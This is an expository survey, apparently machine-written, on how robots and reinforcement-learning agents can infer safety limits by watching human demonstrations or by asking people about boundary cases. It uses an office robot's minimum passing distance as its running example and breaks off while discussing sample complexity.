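# Learning safety limits by asking people about boundary cases or by watching them

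## Safety limits, demonstrations and questions

A safety limit is a restriction on what a machine may do, such as a minimum distance from a person or a maximum speed in a corridor. An engineer can program in a limit that somebody has written down, but often nobody has, and the machine must learn it from people. It can watch people behave safely and infer what they are avoiding, or it can ask them whether particular cases are acceptable. Much of the research on both methods comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

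### Constraints and boundaries

Such a limit is called a safety constraint, a rule that divides states or actions into safe and unsafe. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, for instance where the robot stands, how fast it is moving and where the people are. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write S for the set of all states and define a subset of unsafe states; the rest are safe. The boundary separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones, and a boundary case is one close to it.

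An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying the constraint. Designers define satisfying the constraint in different ways, and Wachi and colleagues compare seven common definitions. The strictest require safety at every step with probability one. Others cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or the expected number of unsafe steps (usually with later steps counting for less). Suppose a delivery robot comes too close to someone on one trip in a hundred, and then stays too close for five steps. Its chance of a violation on any trip is 0.01, while its expected number of unsafe steps per trip, weighting all steps equally, is 0.05. The robot would therefore satisfy a cap of 0.02 on the probability but exceed the same cap on the expected number of unsafe steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on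 Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers methods for inferring constraints from behaviour and uses a coarser distinction. A hard constraint must hold on every run, while a soft one lets some runs exceed the threshold as long as the average does not.

### Constraints and rewards

An agent can trade one reward against another. If it only loses points for coming close to a pedestrian, saving enough time can make up for the loss, whereas a hard constraint forbids coming close whatever the gain. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) showed the difference in a driving simulator in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*. They rewarded the car for holding a target speed and added other driving rules, such as not getting too close to other cars, either as penalties subtracted from that reward or as constraints.

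The researchers then changed the situation but kept the old penalty. When the new task was to pull over to the right, the penalty was so strong that the car failed to do it. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak, and the car tried to drive through them to keep up its speed. The constrained car, without retuning, pulled over safely in the first scenario and stopped before the blockage in the second. Each scenario needed its own penalty weight, and even the smallest weight the researchers found that kept the car within the limit earned less reward than the constraint.

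Some researchers still prefer penalties. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show that a large enough finite penalty on failure always makes the best policy for a task safe, and that raising it further does not harm optimality, although the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. *ROSARL* (2023) argues for improving the reward function instead of specifying a separate safety cost, and its algorithm estimates the penalty as it learns. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues against penalties on practical grounds. A penalty that is too large can keep the agent from exploring enough, one that is too small leads to hazards, and the right balance can be extremely hard to find.

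Learning from several people raises a difficulty of its own. *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) proves that when two people obey the same limit while pursuing different goals, there may be no single penalty that makes both people's behaviour optimal. This is compatible with the result on finite penalties, which applies to failures the agent must avoid entirely. Lindner's result applies to limits that allow a certain expected cost, where the right penalty depends on how much each goal is worth. In both settings the learner's problem remains, because a designer can penalise only the cases that someone has identified as unsafe.

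### Why limits go unwritten

People who give a machine a task rarely list everything it must leave alone. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) attribute this to a lack of time, patience or foresight, and to the mistaken belief that the machine has common sense. Someone may tell a housekeeping robot not to knock over the priceless vase but not think to mention that an open door lets the cat out.

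Other limits are hard to write down because they change with conditions. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway. A small gap between cars is fine in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be larger in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. An experienced driver adjusts the gap without being able to state the rule. Some limits also depend on reactions that nobody knows in advance. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car maker can calculate the travel time of a new controller, but may need to ask passengers whether the ride feels safe and comfortable.

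Even when people do write the rule down, it may be flawed. Lindner cites work by Knox and colleagues, who found that many of the reward functions that researchers had proposed for autonomous driving failed basic consistency checks, and that some had loopholes an agent could exploit.

### A robot and a distance

A robot that shares an office with people might have to stay at least some distance *t* from each person. A pass at distance *d* is safe if *d* ≥ *t* and unsafe otherwise, so the boundary is a single number. The robot does not know *t*. To estimate it, the robot can watch people move around one another or ask someone whether, say, 70 cm is acceptable.

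The scene is simpler than a real office, where the limit would vary with the person and the robot, and perhaps with whether the robot passes in front or behind. But one number is enough to show how evidence from watching people differs from evidence from asking them.

A demonstration is an example of behaviour that the learner observes, and the demonstrator is the person who produces it. Passive learning is learning from examples that the learner did not choose. Suppose the robot sees people pass one another at 150, 110 and 90 cm. If they all respect the limit, *t* is at most 90 cm, and the two wider passes add no further information. To rule out a *t* of 20 cm, the robot would need to see an unsafe case, which demonstrations hardly ever contain. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, observe that a teacher's demonstrations are implicitly labelled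 as positive, since it is unnatural to demonstrate what not to do.

Demonstrators also choose their cases for their own reasons. People in a wide corridor pass at a metre and a half because there is room, so the robot learns little from them about whether 70 cm is acceptable. If every close pass happens at a slow walk, the robot cannot tell whether closeness is acceptable in general or only at low speed. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell an old parable about an army network that learned to tell Soviet from American tanks, apparently very well. Then someone noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network was sorting by brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that would recognise that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask.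 The office robot's data also has a gap, because the people it watches are keeping their distance from each other and not from a robot.

A question, or query, lets the learner choose the case. The basic form is the membership query, "is this case safe?", which a person answers yes or no. That person is called the respondent (theory papers say "oracle"), and learning in which the learner chooses which cases to have labelled is called active learning. The robot can ask about 70 cm even if nobody has ever walked by at that distance. If the answer is yes, *t* is at most 70 cm. If it is no, *t* is more than 70 cm, which is the kind of fact the three observed passes could not supply. A well-placed question can halve the range in which *t* may lie.

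Questions take up people's attention and require them to judge cases that may be hard to imagine and unpleasant to try. Lindner and colleagues avoid the danger of trying such cases by testing their controllers in simulation, where the learner may break the limit any number of times as long as its final choice respects it.

### Forms of question

The simplest question a learner can ask is whether one case is acceptable. In what Cakmak and Thomaz call a label query, the robot carries out a motion and asks whether it did so correctly. The learner controls the whole case and the person answers only yes or no, so a "no" is hard to use when the case is long. If the robot crosses the room, passes two people and is told that this was not acceptable, it does not know which pass was at fault. Asking about one step at a time avoids this problem.

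In a comparison, the respondent says which of two cases is better. A question such as "Was 90 cm better than 70?" is easy to ask, but the answer only ranks the two passes. It doesn't locate the safety limit, because both passes may be safe or both unsafe. The preference may also have nothing to do with safety, as when the person favours the closer pass because the coffee arrived sooner. Methods that learn constraints from comparisons often collect separate judgements of helpfulness and safety to address this problem. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats that separation as unrealistic and starts from preferences that mix several unknown objectives.

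A feature question is about some aspect of the task in general, so one answer settles many cases. For example, the answer to "May I move boxes?" covers every box and every route past it. Cakmak and Thomaz sort feature questions into four kinds. In the office, these would be roughly "Does it matter which side I pass on?", "Do I have to pass behind you?", "Can I pass at 70 cm?" and "How close can I come?" The last, an open question, would give the robot the limit in one reply if the person could name the number, but many people could not. When Cakmak and Thomaz had people learn tasks themselves, the learners used open questions least.

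The learner can also request a demonstration, such as "show me how you would get past someone in this doorway." The learner chooses the situation and the person chooses how to act, so the learner has less control than when it asks for a verdict but more than when it only watches. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks the start and end points of the requested movement. It places them as close as it can to a point it predicts is unsafe, subject to a safety margin and a minimum probability that the start and end points are themselves safe. The aim is for the demonstrator's path to run right along the boundary.

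### Two kinds of error and the cautious default

A learner can mistake an unsafe case for a safe one, or the reverse. Suppose *t* is 80 cm. A robot that estimates it at 60 cm will pass someone at 70 cm and crowd or hurt them. A robot that estimates it at 120 cm will refuse a pass at 100 cm that everybody would have accepted, and will take the long way round. The low estimate harms a bystander, and the harm may be irreversible, while the high estimate mostly causes delay. Delay can still be serious if the robot is carrying medicine. The delays can also continue, because a robot that never passes at 100 cm never learns that it could have.

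Where one mistake can be catastrophic, Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after some period. They consider methods that are right about 95% of the time insufficient. One of their research proposals is to train classifiers on "conservative concepts", which exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases even if some of these would have qualified.

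The simplest such policy is to treat whatever is unknown as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' planner sorts the features of the environment into free ones, which the agent knows it may change, locked ones, which it knows it must not change, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked. In the office, a robot that has seen no pass closer than 90 cm would stay at least 90 cm away. If it asks about 70 cm and is told yes, it may come that close. If it is told no, it still stays 90 cm away, but it need not ask about 60. Evidence can only widen what the robot may do under this default, so the dangerous mistakes are a false yes and a demonstrator who was not behaving safely.

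Lindner applies the same caution to learning from demonstrations alone. Suppose two demonstrated policies have expected costs *J*₁ and *J*₂, both at or below the permitted threshold. If cost is a linear function of measurable features of behaviour, a policy whose features are a mixture of theirs in proportions *λ* and 1 − *λ* has cost *λJ*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*J*₂, which cannot exceed the threshold either. The learner therefore permits only policies whose features are mixtures of those it has seen. Lindner proves that this is the largest set it can permit with certainty, because any policy outside the set would break some constraint that fits all the demonstrations. If distance were the only feature and the learner had seen passes at 90 and 150 cm, it would permit any distance between them. It would not permit 80 cm, or even 2 metres, because the method does not assume that more room is safer. The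 office robot avoids this problem only because its designer has told it that greater distance is safer.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, take a less strict approach. They try to balance caution against high-reward behaviour that may include some unsafe steps.

An example from Zhang and colleagues makes a clear case for loosening the default. A robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The shortest route dirties a carpet. Two others involve moving boxes, which may hold something fragile, and opening a closed door. A fourth goes around the boxes but still requires opening the door. The robot does not have permission to do any of these things, so the default rules out all four routes, leaving a longer route at best and possibly none. If the user says that the door may be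 opened, the fourth route becomes available.

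## What safe behaviour reveals about a limit

On its own, a safe pass at 90 cm shows only that 90 cm is acceptable. A learner can infer more if it knows what the person was trying to do. If someone in a hurry walks around a patch of empty floor, the shorter route across it was probably off limits, so the learner has evidence about an unsafe case that nobody demonstrated. Most methods for inferring constraints from behaviour rely on this inference, but they differ in how much they assume about the person making the detour.

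### Paths the demonstrator turned down

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) make strict assumptions. The demonstrator minimises a known objective, such as path length, and finds the best path that all the constraints permit. The learner knows this objective, the start and the goal, and how the system moves. Any path that does better on the objective than the demonstrated one and breaks no known constraint must therefore break the unknown constraint, because the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it over the demonstrated path.

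There may be infinitely many such paths, so the method first samples them using a procedure called hit-and-run. It starts from one of these paths, picks a random direction in the space of paths, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of such paths, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly.

It then divides the space into cells and gives each a value of 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be 0. Along each more efficient path, the values must add up to at least 1, because at least one of its cells is unsafe. Finding values that meet all these conditions is an integer program, a standard kind of problem with good solvers.

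Suppose the direct route across an office runs through cells A and B, and a person walks around both. Then A + B ≥ 1, meaning at least one of the cells is unsafe. If someone later walks through A, then A = 0 and B must be unsafe. To find cells that must be unsafe, the method assumes one cell is safe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, that cell is unsafe in every set that fits the data.

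Chou and colleagues tested a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, where there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible unsafe sets. After four demonstrations, the version space (the sets consistent with all the evidence so far) contained 256 candidates when they used only the safe cells, and three when they also used the more efficient paths that the demonstrator didn't take.

A long path that the demonstrator avoided is weak evidence, since any of its cells could be unsafe. The method therefore varies one short stretch of the demonstrated path at a time and keeps the rest fixed. If a more efficient alternative differs in a single cell, that cell must be unsafe.

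### Which part of a constraint is learnable

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the system moves at most a distance Δ*x* in one time step, the learner can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δ*x* of the edge of the unsafe region. To conclude that one state on a more efficient path is unsafe, the learner has to know that every other state on the path is safe. The unsafe state is then a single step from a safe one, so it must be within Δ*x* of the edge. As the time step shrinks towards zero, the region the learner can prove unsafe shrinks to the boundary.

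A complete shell would be enough for many robots, because a robot whose steps are no longer than Δ*x* cannot enter the unsafe region without first landing in the shell. A robot with longer steps could step over the shell.

In practice the shell has gaps. When the cost is path length and the demonstrator walks in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so that stretch gives no evidence about what lies beside it. Long straight edges of an unsafe region are similarly hard to learn, because no shorter path has exactly one state in the region. The three candidates left over in the grid example differ in two cells, and no task has a lower-cost path that goes through only one of them. More demonstrations with the same cost would not show which candidate is correct.

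### The most likely constraint

Real people do not always take the cheapest path. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the perfect optimiser with a noisy one. They borrow their model of behaviour from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what an agent does. Under a constraint *C*, the probability of a path *ξ* is

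*P*(*ξ* | *C*) = exp(*βR*(*ξ*)) / *Z*(*C*) if *C* permits *ξ*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *R*(*ξ*) is the path's reward, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*βR*) over all permitted paths. *β* measures how strongly the demonstrator favours paths with higher reward. At *β* = 0 all permitted paths are equally likely, and as *β* grows the demonstrator behaves more like a perfect optimiser.

The learner looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. The numerator does not depend on *C*, so only a smaller *Z*(*C*) can raise the probability. The best constraint therefore forbids as many high-reward paths as possible without forbidding any that a demonstrator took.

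Suppose there are two routes to the printer, with rewards of −2 and −4, and *β* = 1. With no constraint, a person would take the worse route about 12% of the time, so one such trip is weak evidence that the better route is forbidden. Ten such trips in a row would have a probability of about six in ten billion with no constraint, but would be certain if the better route were forbidden. With *β* = 0.1, an unconstrained person would take the worse route 45% of the time, and ten times in a row about once in 3,000 tries, so the same ten trips are much weaker evidence of a constraint when a person's choices depend little on reward.

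If the learner may choose any constraint, maximum likelihood always selects the one that forbids everything nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time, each ruling out a single state, action or feature of the environment. In each round, the algorithm adds the constraint that removes the most probability from the paths still allowed, and it stops when the improvement in fit drops below a threshold. A low threshold lets in spurious constraints, especially when there are few demonstrations.

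The algorithm was tested on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. On a grid of one-foot squares, the algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

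Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions lead from one to another. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove both requirements. The name of their paper is also the general name for inferring the constraints an agent obeys from its demonstrations. They train a neural network *ζ* that gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A path's score *ζ*(*τ*) is the product of the scores of its steps. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to maximise

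*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*βr*(*τ*ᵢ) + log *ζ*(*τ*ᵢ)] − log ∫ exp(*βr*(*τ*)) *ζ*(*τ*) d*τ*,

where *τ*₁ to *τ*_N are the demonstrations and *r* is the known reward. This is the logarithm of Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, with the network in place of a yes-or-no constraint. The sum rises when the network permits the demonstrated paths. The integral grows when it permits other paths that earn a high reward, and that lowers the total.

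Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. Then the network is adjusted to raise the scores of the demonstrated paths and lower those of the agent's paths. Once the agent behaves like the demonstrator, the two adjustments cancel and learning stops. A further term pulls all scores towards 1 to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary.

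Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. Because the expert chose the slower route, the agent can learn to stay off the lower bridge without learning anything about lions.

The method still assumes a known reward, a noisily optimal demonstrator, hard limits and an environment without chance events. Anwar and colleagues defend the known reward by arguing that most tasks have the form "do this without doing those other things", where the first half is usually easy to write down. That is plausible for a walk to the printer, but less so for driving, where people weigh speed against comfort differently.

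In one experiment, researchers learned a limit on position from the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot, then applied it to a simple point-shaped robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert that knew the limit. However, a count of violations alone cannot show that a learner has found the right limit. Two rival methods also led to no violations, but their constraints forbade so much that the robots did worse than robots trained with no constraint.

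### Learning from safe examples only

A learner that does not know the demonstrator's goal cannot work out which other paths would have served that goal better, so it has only the safe cases to learn from. How much it can infer about the limit from them depends on its hypothesis class, the set of candidate constraints it considers.

Suppose the office limit concerns speed as well as distance, and the safe cases form a box, which combines a range of distances with a range of speeds. The robot sees safe passes at 90 cm and 0.8 metres per second, at 110 cm and 0.6 metres per second, and at 150 cm and 1.4 metres per second. The smallest box around them runs from 90 to 150 cm and from 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second. The true box contains all three passes, so it also contains this smallest box, and the robot can safely permit everything inside it. This works because the overlap of two boxes is also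 a box. The overlap of all the boxes that fit the data is therefore a box that fits the data, and it lies within the true one. The same argument holds for any class that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any of its members is also in the class.

This method fails when the safe region is a half-plane, meaning everything on one side of a straight line. A more realistic rule, for example, might require more room at higher speeds, so that the boundary is a sloping line on a chart of distance against speed. The overlap of two half-planes is usually a wedge, which is not a half-plane. There is no smallest half-plane containing the three passes, because the line can touch them at many different angles. Any angle the learner picks may be wrong, and a wrong angle would permit an unlimited range of unsafe cases. Unsafe examples near the line could rule out most of the wrong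 angles.

The guarantee for boxes also depends on realisability, the assumption that the true constraint is in the hypothesis class. The smallest box in the example includes a close, fast pass that nobody demonstrated, at 90 cm and 1.4 metres per second. That pass is safe if the true limit is a box, but if the limit is a sloping line, the robot may pass far too close to someone at that speed.

Without choosing a line, the learner can permit the cases that every fitting half-plane permits. These cases form the convex hull of the data, which here is the triangle with the three passes at its corners. The close, fast pass lies outside it. The triangle is not a half-plane, but it is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), as is any intersection of convex sets.

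*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same construction to the average features of a policy, permitting only mixtures of demonstrated policies. It also shows when this leads to good performance. The permitted policies are safe as long as the demonstrations are safe and the features are the right ones. For the permitted set to grow until it no longer limits the learner's performance, the demonstrators must also be optimal or nearly so, and their goals must vary enough. If rewards are linear in the features, the best safe policy for a given goal can be found at a corner of the true safe set. Once the demonstrations include every corner that is best for some future goal, the hull contains the best safe policy for each of those goals.

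The researchers tested this at a simulated four-way junction. The learner saw only cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight on. It kept to the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When the permitted set was small, the policy search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car waited in front of the junction instead. Methods that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and distances to other vehicles.

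Lindner and colleagues prove that inferring a reward can fail even with a perfect demonstration. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy may have to be random, such as one that takes a risky short cut on one trip in five. Without a constraint, a reward function always has at least one optimal policy that is not random, and that policy may take the short cut every time.

### Where watching goes wrong

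People often stay further from a limit than safety requires. Suppose the true limit is 60 cm, but everyone passes at 90 because they like the space. A learner that assumes they are optimising exactly will conclude that passing any closer is forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration's cost (the quantity the person is trying to minimise, such as distance) to exceed that of the best safe path by up to a fraction *δ*. Only paths with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + *δ* are then certain to be unsafe. With *δ* at 10%, a walk of 22 metres rules out only paths shorter than 20. The wider the margin, the less the learner can conclude. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated paths as certainly unsafe if their cost was more than 10% below the demonstration's. They gave the other lower-cost paths a probability of being unsafe that fell to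 zero as their cost approached the demonstration's. This test produced the largest error of any of their experiments.

The learner becomes too cautious when demonstrators keep a margin from the limit, and too permissive when one of them breaks it. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one person squeezing past at 40 cm would prevent it from learning a 60 cm limit that everyone else had kept. The smallest-box rule has the same weakness because it expands the box to include the violation.

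Safe behaviour does not reveal a limit that nobody has a reason to break. Scobee and Sastry ran a simulation in which an agent had to cross a grid from the bottom left to the bottom right and was forbidden to move diagonally up and to the left. None of the 100 demonstrations included that move, but few demonstrators would have made it even if it were allowed, because it leads away from the goal. The algorithm did not detect the prohibition. This does no harm until the agent gets a task whose quickest route includes that move. Likewise, watching an office on ordinary days provides no evidence about whether the server room is off limits if nobody has a reason to enter it.

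A learner that misunderstands people's goal can infer limits that do not exist. If people walk along the windows because they enjoy the view, a learner that thinks they want the shortest path will infer a forbidden zone in the middle of the room. Chou and colleagues assume a known objective function for this reason. Otherwise, they argue, it is unclear whether a demonstrator moved a certain way to avoid a penalty or to serve the task.

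Even if the learner has the right goal, several constraints may explain the same behaviour. Someone who steers clear of a doorway may be avoiding the swing of the door or the wet floor beneath it, and only the first is still a reason to avoid the doorway once the floor dries. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that methods of this kind usually look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. That is a reasonable way to avoid inventing limits, but it treats doubtful cases as permitted, which is riskier than treating them as forbidden.

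### Demonstrations from many tasks

One remedy is to watch people do different tasks in the same place. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A learner that has seen only one task cannot tell which of the places the demonstrator never went are unsafe, so it tends to forbid them all. A second task may take someone through some of those places and show that they are safe.

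Their method is a game between a constraint and a set of agents, one for each task. Each agent earns as much as it can on its own task within the current constraint. The constraint then changes to one that charges the agents as much as possible relative to the demonstrators, summed over all the tasks:

max over *c* of Σₖ [*J*(*π*ₖ, *c*) − *J*(*π*ₖᴱ, *c*)],

where *J*(*π*, *c*) is the total cost of policy *π* under constraint *c*, *π*ₖ is the agent for task *k* and *π*ₖᴱ is the demonstrator. The method considers only constraints that the demonstrators themselves satisfy.

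Kim and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze whose walls the agent could pass through for a penalty. From demonstrations of one task, the learner inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately did not help, whether the ten constraints were averaged or combined to forbid anything that any one of them forbade. When the learner used all ten sets of demonstrations together, it approximately recovered the actual walls.

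Kim and colleagues show that to recover a constraint exactly, the demonstrators must be optimal and each demonstration must be tight, meaning that it stops at the boundary even though some unsafe policy would have earned more. In their general setting, the learner needs as many independent demonstrators of this kind as there are combinations of state and action, so a grid with 100 cells and four moves would need 400.

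They regard exact recovery as the wrong aim for realistic problems and prove a weaker guarantee. If the demonstrated and future tasks come from the same distribution, then with enough demonstrated tasks the learned policies are, on average, nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward. A rare task that leads somewhere dangerous has little effect on that average, and the guarantee doesn't cover entirely new kinds of task.

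Kim and colleagues object that Lindner's approach makes the learner replay what the demonstrators did, so it may perform very badly on a new task. The junction experiment partly counters this objection, since the car drove straight on after demonstrations of turns only. Kim's method requires the goal of each task and a sensible class of constraints, but it can permit behaviour outside the mixtures. Lindner's method doesn't require the goals, and it guarantees that each policy it permits is safe as long as the features are right, but its learner may have to stand still.

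*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares inferring a constraint from demonstrations with the simpler approach of adding a correction to the known reward so that the demonstrated behaviour becomes optimal. The correction takes fewer samples to learn, but it may no longer keep the agent safe in a new environment, much as the fixed penalties in the driving simulator failed when the situation changed. Transferring an inferred constraint instead can mitigate this problem.

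Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) are concerned with the scoring of whole paths. When a path's score is the product of its steps' scores, one unfamiliar step can give an otherwise good path a low score. High rewards can also outweigh doubts about safety. A step with a score of 0.5 halves a path's weight, but at *β* = 1 one extra unit of reward multiplies the weight by about 2.7, so the learner may prefer a path with only an even chance of being safe.

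The SafeQIL algorithm evaluates single steps rather than whole paths. It estimates the long-run value of each action, counting the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in states that do not. It also tries to keep the value of actions in unfamiliar states below that of the closest demonstrated step. An agent that has strayed can then learn which action leads back to familiar states, which it could not learn from a single judgment of the whole path. But SafeQIL treats resemblance to the demonstrations as a sign of safety and does not try to recover the constraint, so it treats a safe region that no demonstrator visited as potentially unsafe.

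### Failure and the point of no return

An ideal learner may still recover something other than the rule the demonstrator had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver crossing a forest, where failure means hitting a tree. A car heading for a tree at full speed from a metre away will hit it whatever the driver does, so a good driver also avoids getting into that state. The backward reachable tube is control engineers' term for the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failures themselves.

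Qadri and colleagues prove that avoiding the trees and avoiding the whole tube lead to the same best behaviour, so no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish the two constraints. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the learner infers the tube. It marks states as unsafe if an unconstrained agent would visit them and the demonstrator never does, and these are the states from which hitting a tree is unavoidable. The proof requires demonstrations that cover every safe state, which is difficult to arrange with one task and easier with many.

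The tube depends on how the machine moves. A trolley travelling at 1 metre per second that can slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop, while one with brakes four times as strong needs 25 cm. A learner that watched the first trolley approach a wall at that speed would conclude that anything under a metre is forbidden, although the second could safely go much closer.

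Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. They trained demonstrators for an agile and a sluggish version of the car on about 200 combinations of start and goal. The constraint inferred from the sluggish car covered a larger area, and both constraints resembled the tubes they had computed directly. Earlier experiments had mostly used agile systems, in which the tube is barely larger than the failures, and the researchers think this is why no one had noticed the difference.

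This qualifies the claim that constraints transfer well. A limit learned from a sluggish machine restricts an agile one more than necessary. A limit learned from a very agile machine is close to the true set of failures, and a sluggish machine can use it if it plans ahead and allows for its own braking ability. If it only checks whether its present state is forbidden, it will react too late. The office robot learns from people, who can stop or step aside almost instantly, while the robot may be heavy.

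As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest inferring a constraint from each of several demonstrators with different abilities and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Those states should approximate the failures themselves, since the states from which failure is inevitable differ from one machine to the next.

### When watching is enough

A learner can establish a limit by watching alone when it knows the demonstrator's goal, the demonstrator pursues that goal almost optimally, the demonstrations are tight, and the learner describes the cases in the right terms. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a robot slips on hillsides steeper than a certain gradient. They told the learner that the limit concerned steepness, and it recovered the threshold of 0.05 exactly, on a scale with steps of 0.005, from one demonstrated path. A learner that described cases by their position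 on the map would have had to discover every dangerous slope separately.

Near-optimal behaviour matters more for finding the exact limit than for staying safe. Kim and colleagues recovered limits on speed and position for a simulated walking robot when they told the learner which measurements each limit involved. When they added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the learned limits no longer matched the true ones exactly, but the resulting policies were still as safe as the demonstrators and earned more reward.

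In the office, the best evidence would come from people hurrying through a narrow passage, where every extra centimetre of clearance slows them down. If they all keep 60 cm apart, their limit is probably 60 cm. A learner that knows a person's goal can check whether the limit constrained them by working out whether passing closer would have served them better. Without knowing the goal, it cannot tell whether the person stopped at the limit or had no wish to come closer.

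## How many questions a limit takes

Suppose the office robot starts with a range of 0 to 2 metres for *t*, and its designer wants to narrow that range to 1 cm or less. The robot first asks about a pass at 1 metre, the middle of the range, and either answer rules out half of it. It then asks about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Seven correct answers would leave a range of about 1.6 cm, so the robot needs eight, which leave 200/2⁸, or about 0.8 cm.

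If *t* is 60 cm, the robot gets a yes at 100, 75, 62.5, 60.9 and 60.2 cm and a no at 50, 56.3 and 59.4 cm. These answers place *t* between 59.4 and 60.2 cm, so if the robot keeps 60.2 cm away, it stays less than a centimetre farther away than it needs to.

Watching people is slower than asking them. Suppose people pass one another at distances spread evenly between 60 cm and 2 metres, and the robot adopts the closest pass it has seen as its limit. On average, *n* random passes divide the 1.4 metres into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the expected gap between the true limit and the closest pass is 1.4/(*n* + 1) metres. This falls to 1 cm after 139 passes, but the robot needs 418 for a 95% chance of a gap under 1 cm. The difference between asking and watching grows with the precision required. Getting within 1 mm takes 11 questions, three more than getting within 1 cm, whereas the expected gap from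 watching falls to 1 mm only after 1,399 passes.

A robot that has only watched also cannot calculate how close its estimate is to the true limit, because the formula requires that limit. If nobody ever comes closer than 90 cm, a gap of 30 cm remains however many passes the robot watches, while asking eight questions works as well as before.

However, one tight demonstration, such as a hurried squeeze through a narrow passage at 60 cm, can be enough to identify the limit. The robot can then check this limit with one question, because an answer of no to 59 cm would show that *t* is more than 59.

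### Random examples and chosen ones

Theorists usually compare questions with random examples that somebody has labelled safe or unsafe. A learner gets more information from these examples than from demonstrations, because the examples include unsafe cases. The learner's error, *ε*, is the probability that its rule is wrong about a new case drawn in the same way. According to Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, learning a single threshold takes about 1/*ε* random examples or log(1/*ε*) questions, ignoring constant factors. Random examples are wasteful because few of them fall near the boundary. Once the robot has narrowed *t* to a range that contains 1% of all passes, 99 random passes in 100 add nothing.

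Castro, Kalish and colleagues tested people on the same problem in *Human Active Learning*. They asked 33 students to find the shape at which imaginary alien eggs switched from hatching snakes to hatching birds. Students who chose which eggs to test did better than those who saw random eggs, as long as few of the labels were wrong. Their error fell exponentially with the number of eggs, though more slowly than the best algorithm's.

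For more complicated constraints, the number of random examples needed depends on how varied the hypothesis class is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidate constraints can divide into safe and unsafe in every possible way. For a minimum distance it is 1, because a candidate can permit or forbid a pass at 70 cm, but none can permit 70 cm and forbid 100 cm. For half-planes on the chart of distance against speed it is 3, because straight lines can split some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen. For boxes it is 4.

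With *d* for the VC dimension and *δ* for the acceptable chance of an unlucky sample, the number of random examples needed is of order

(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

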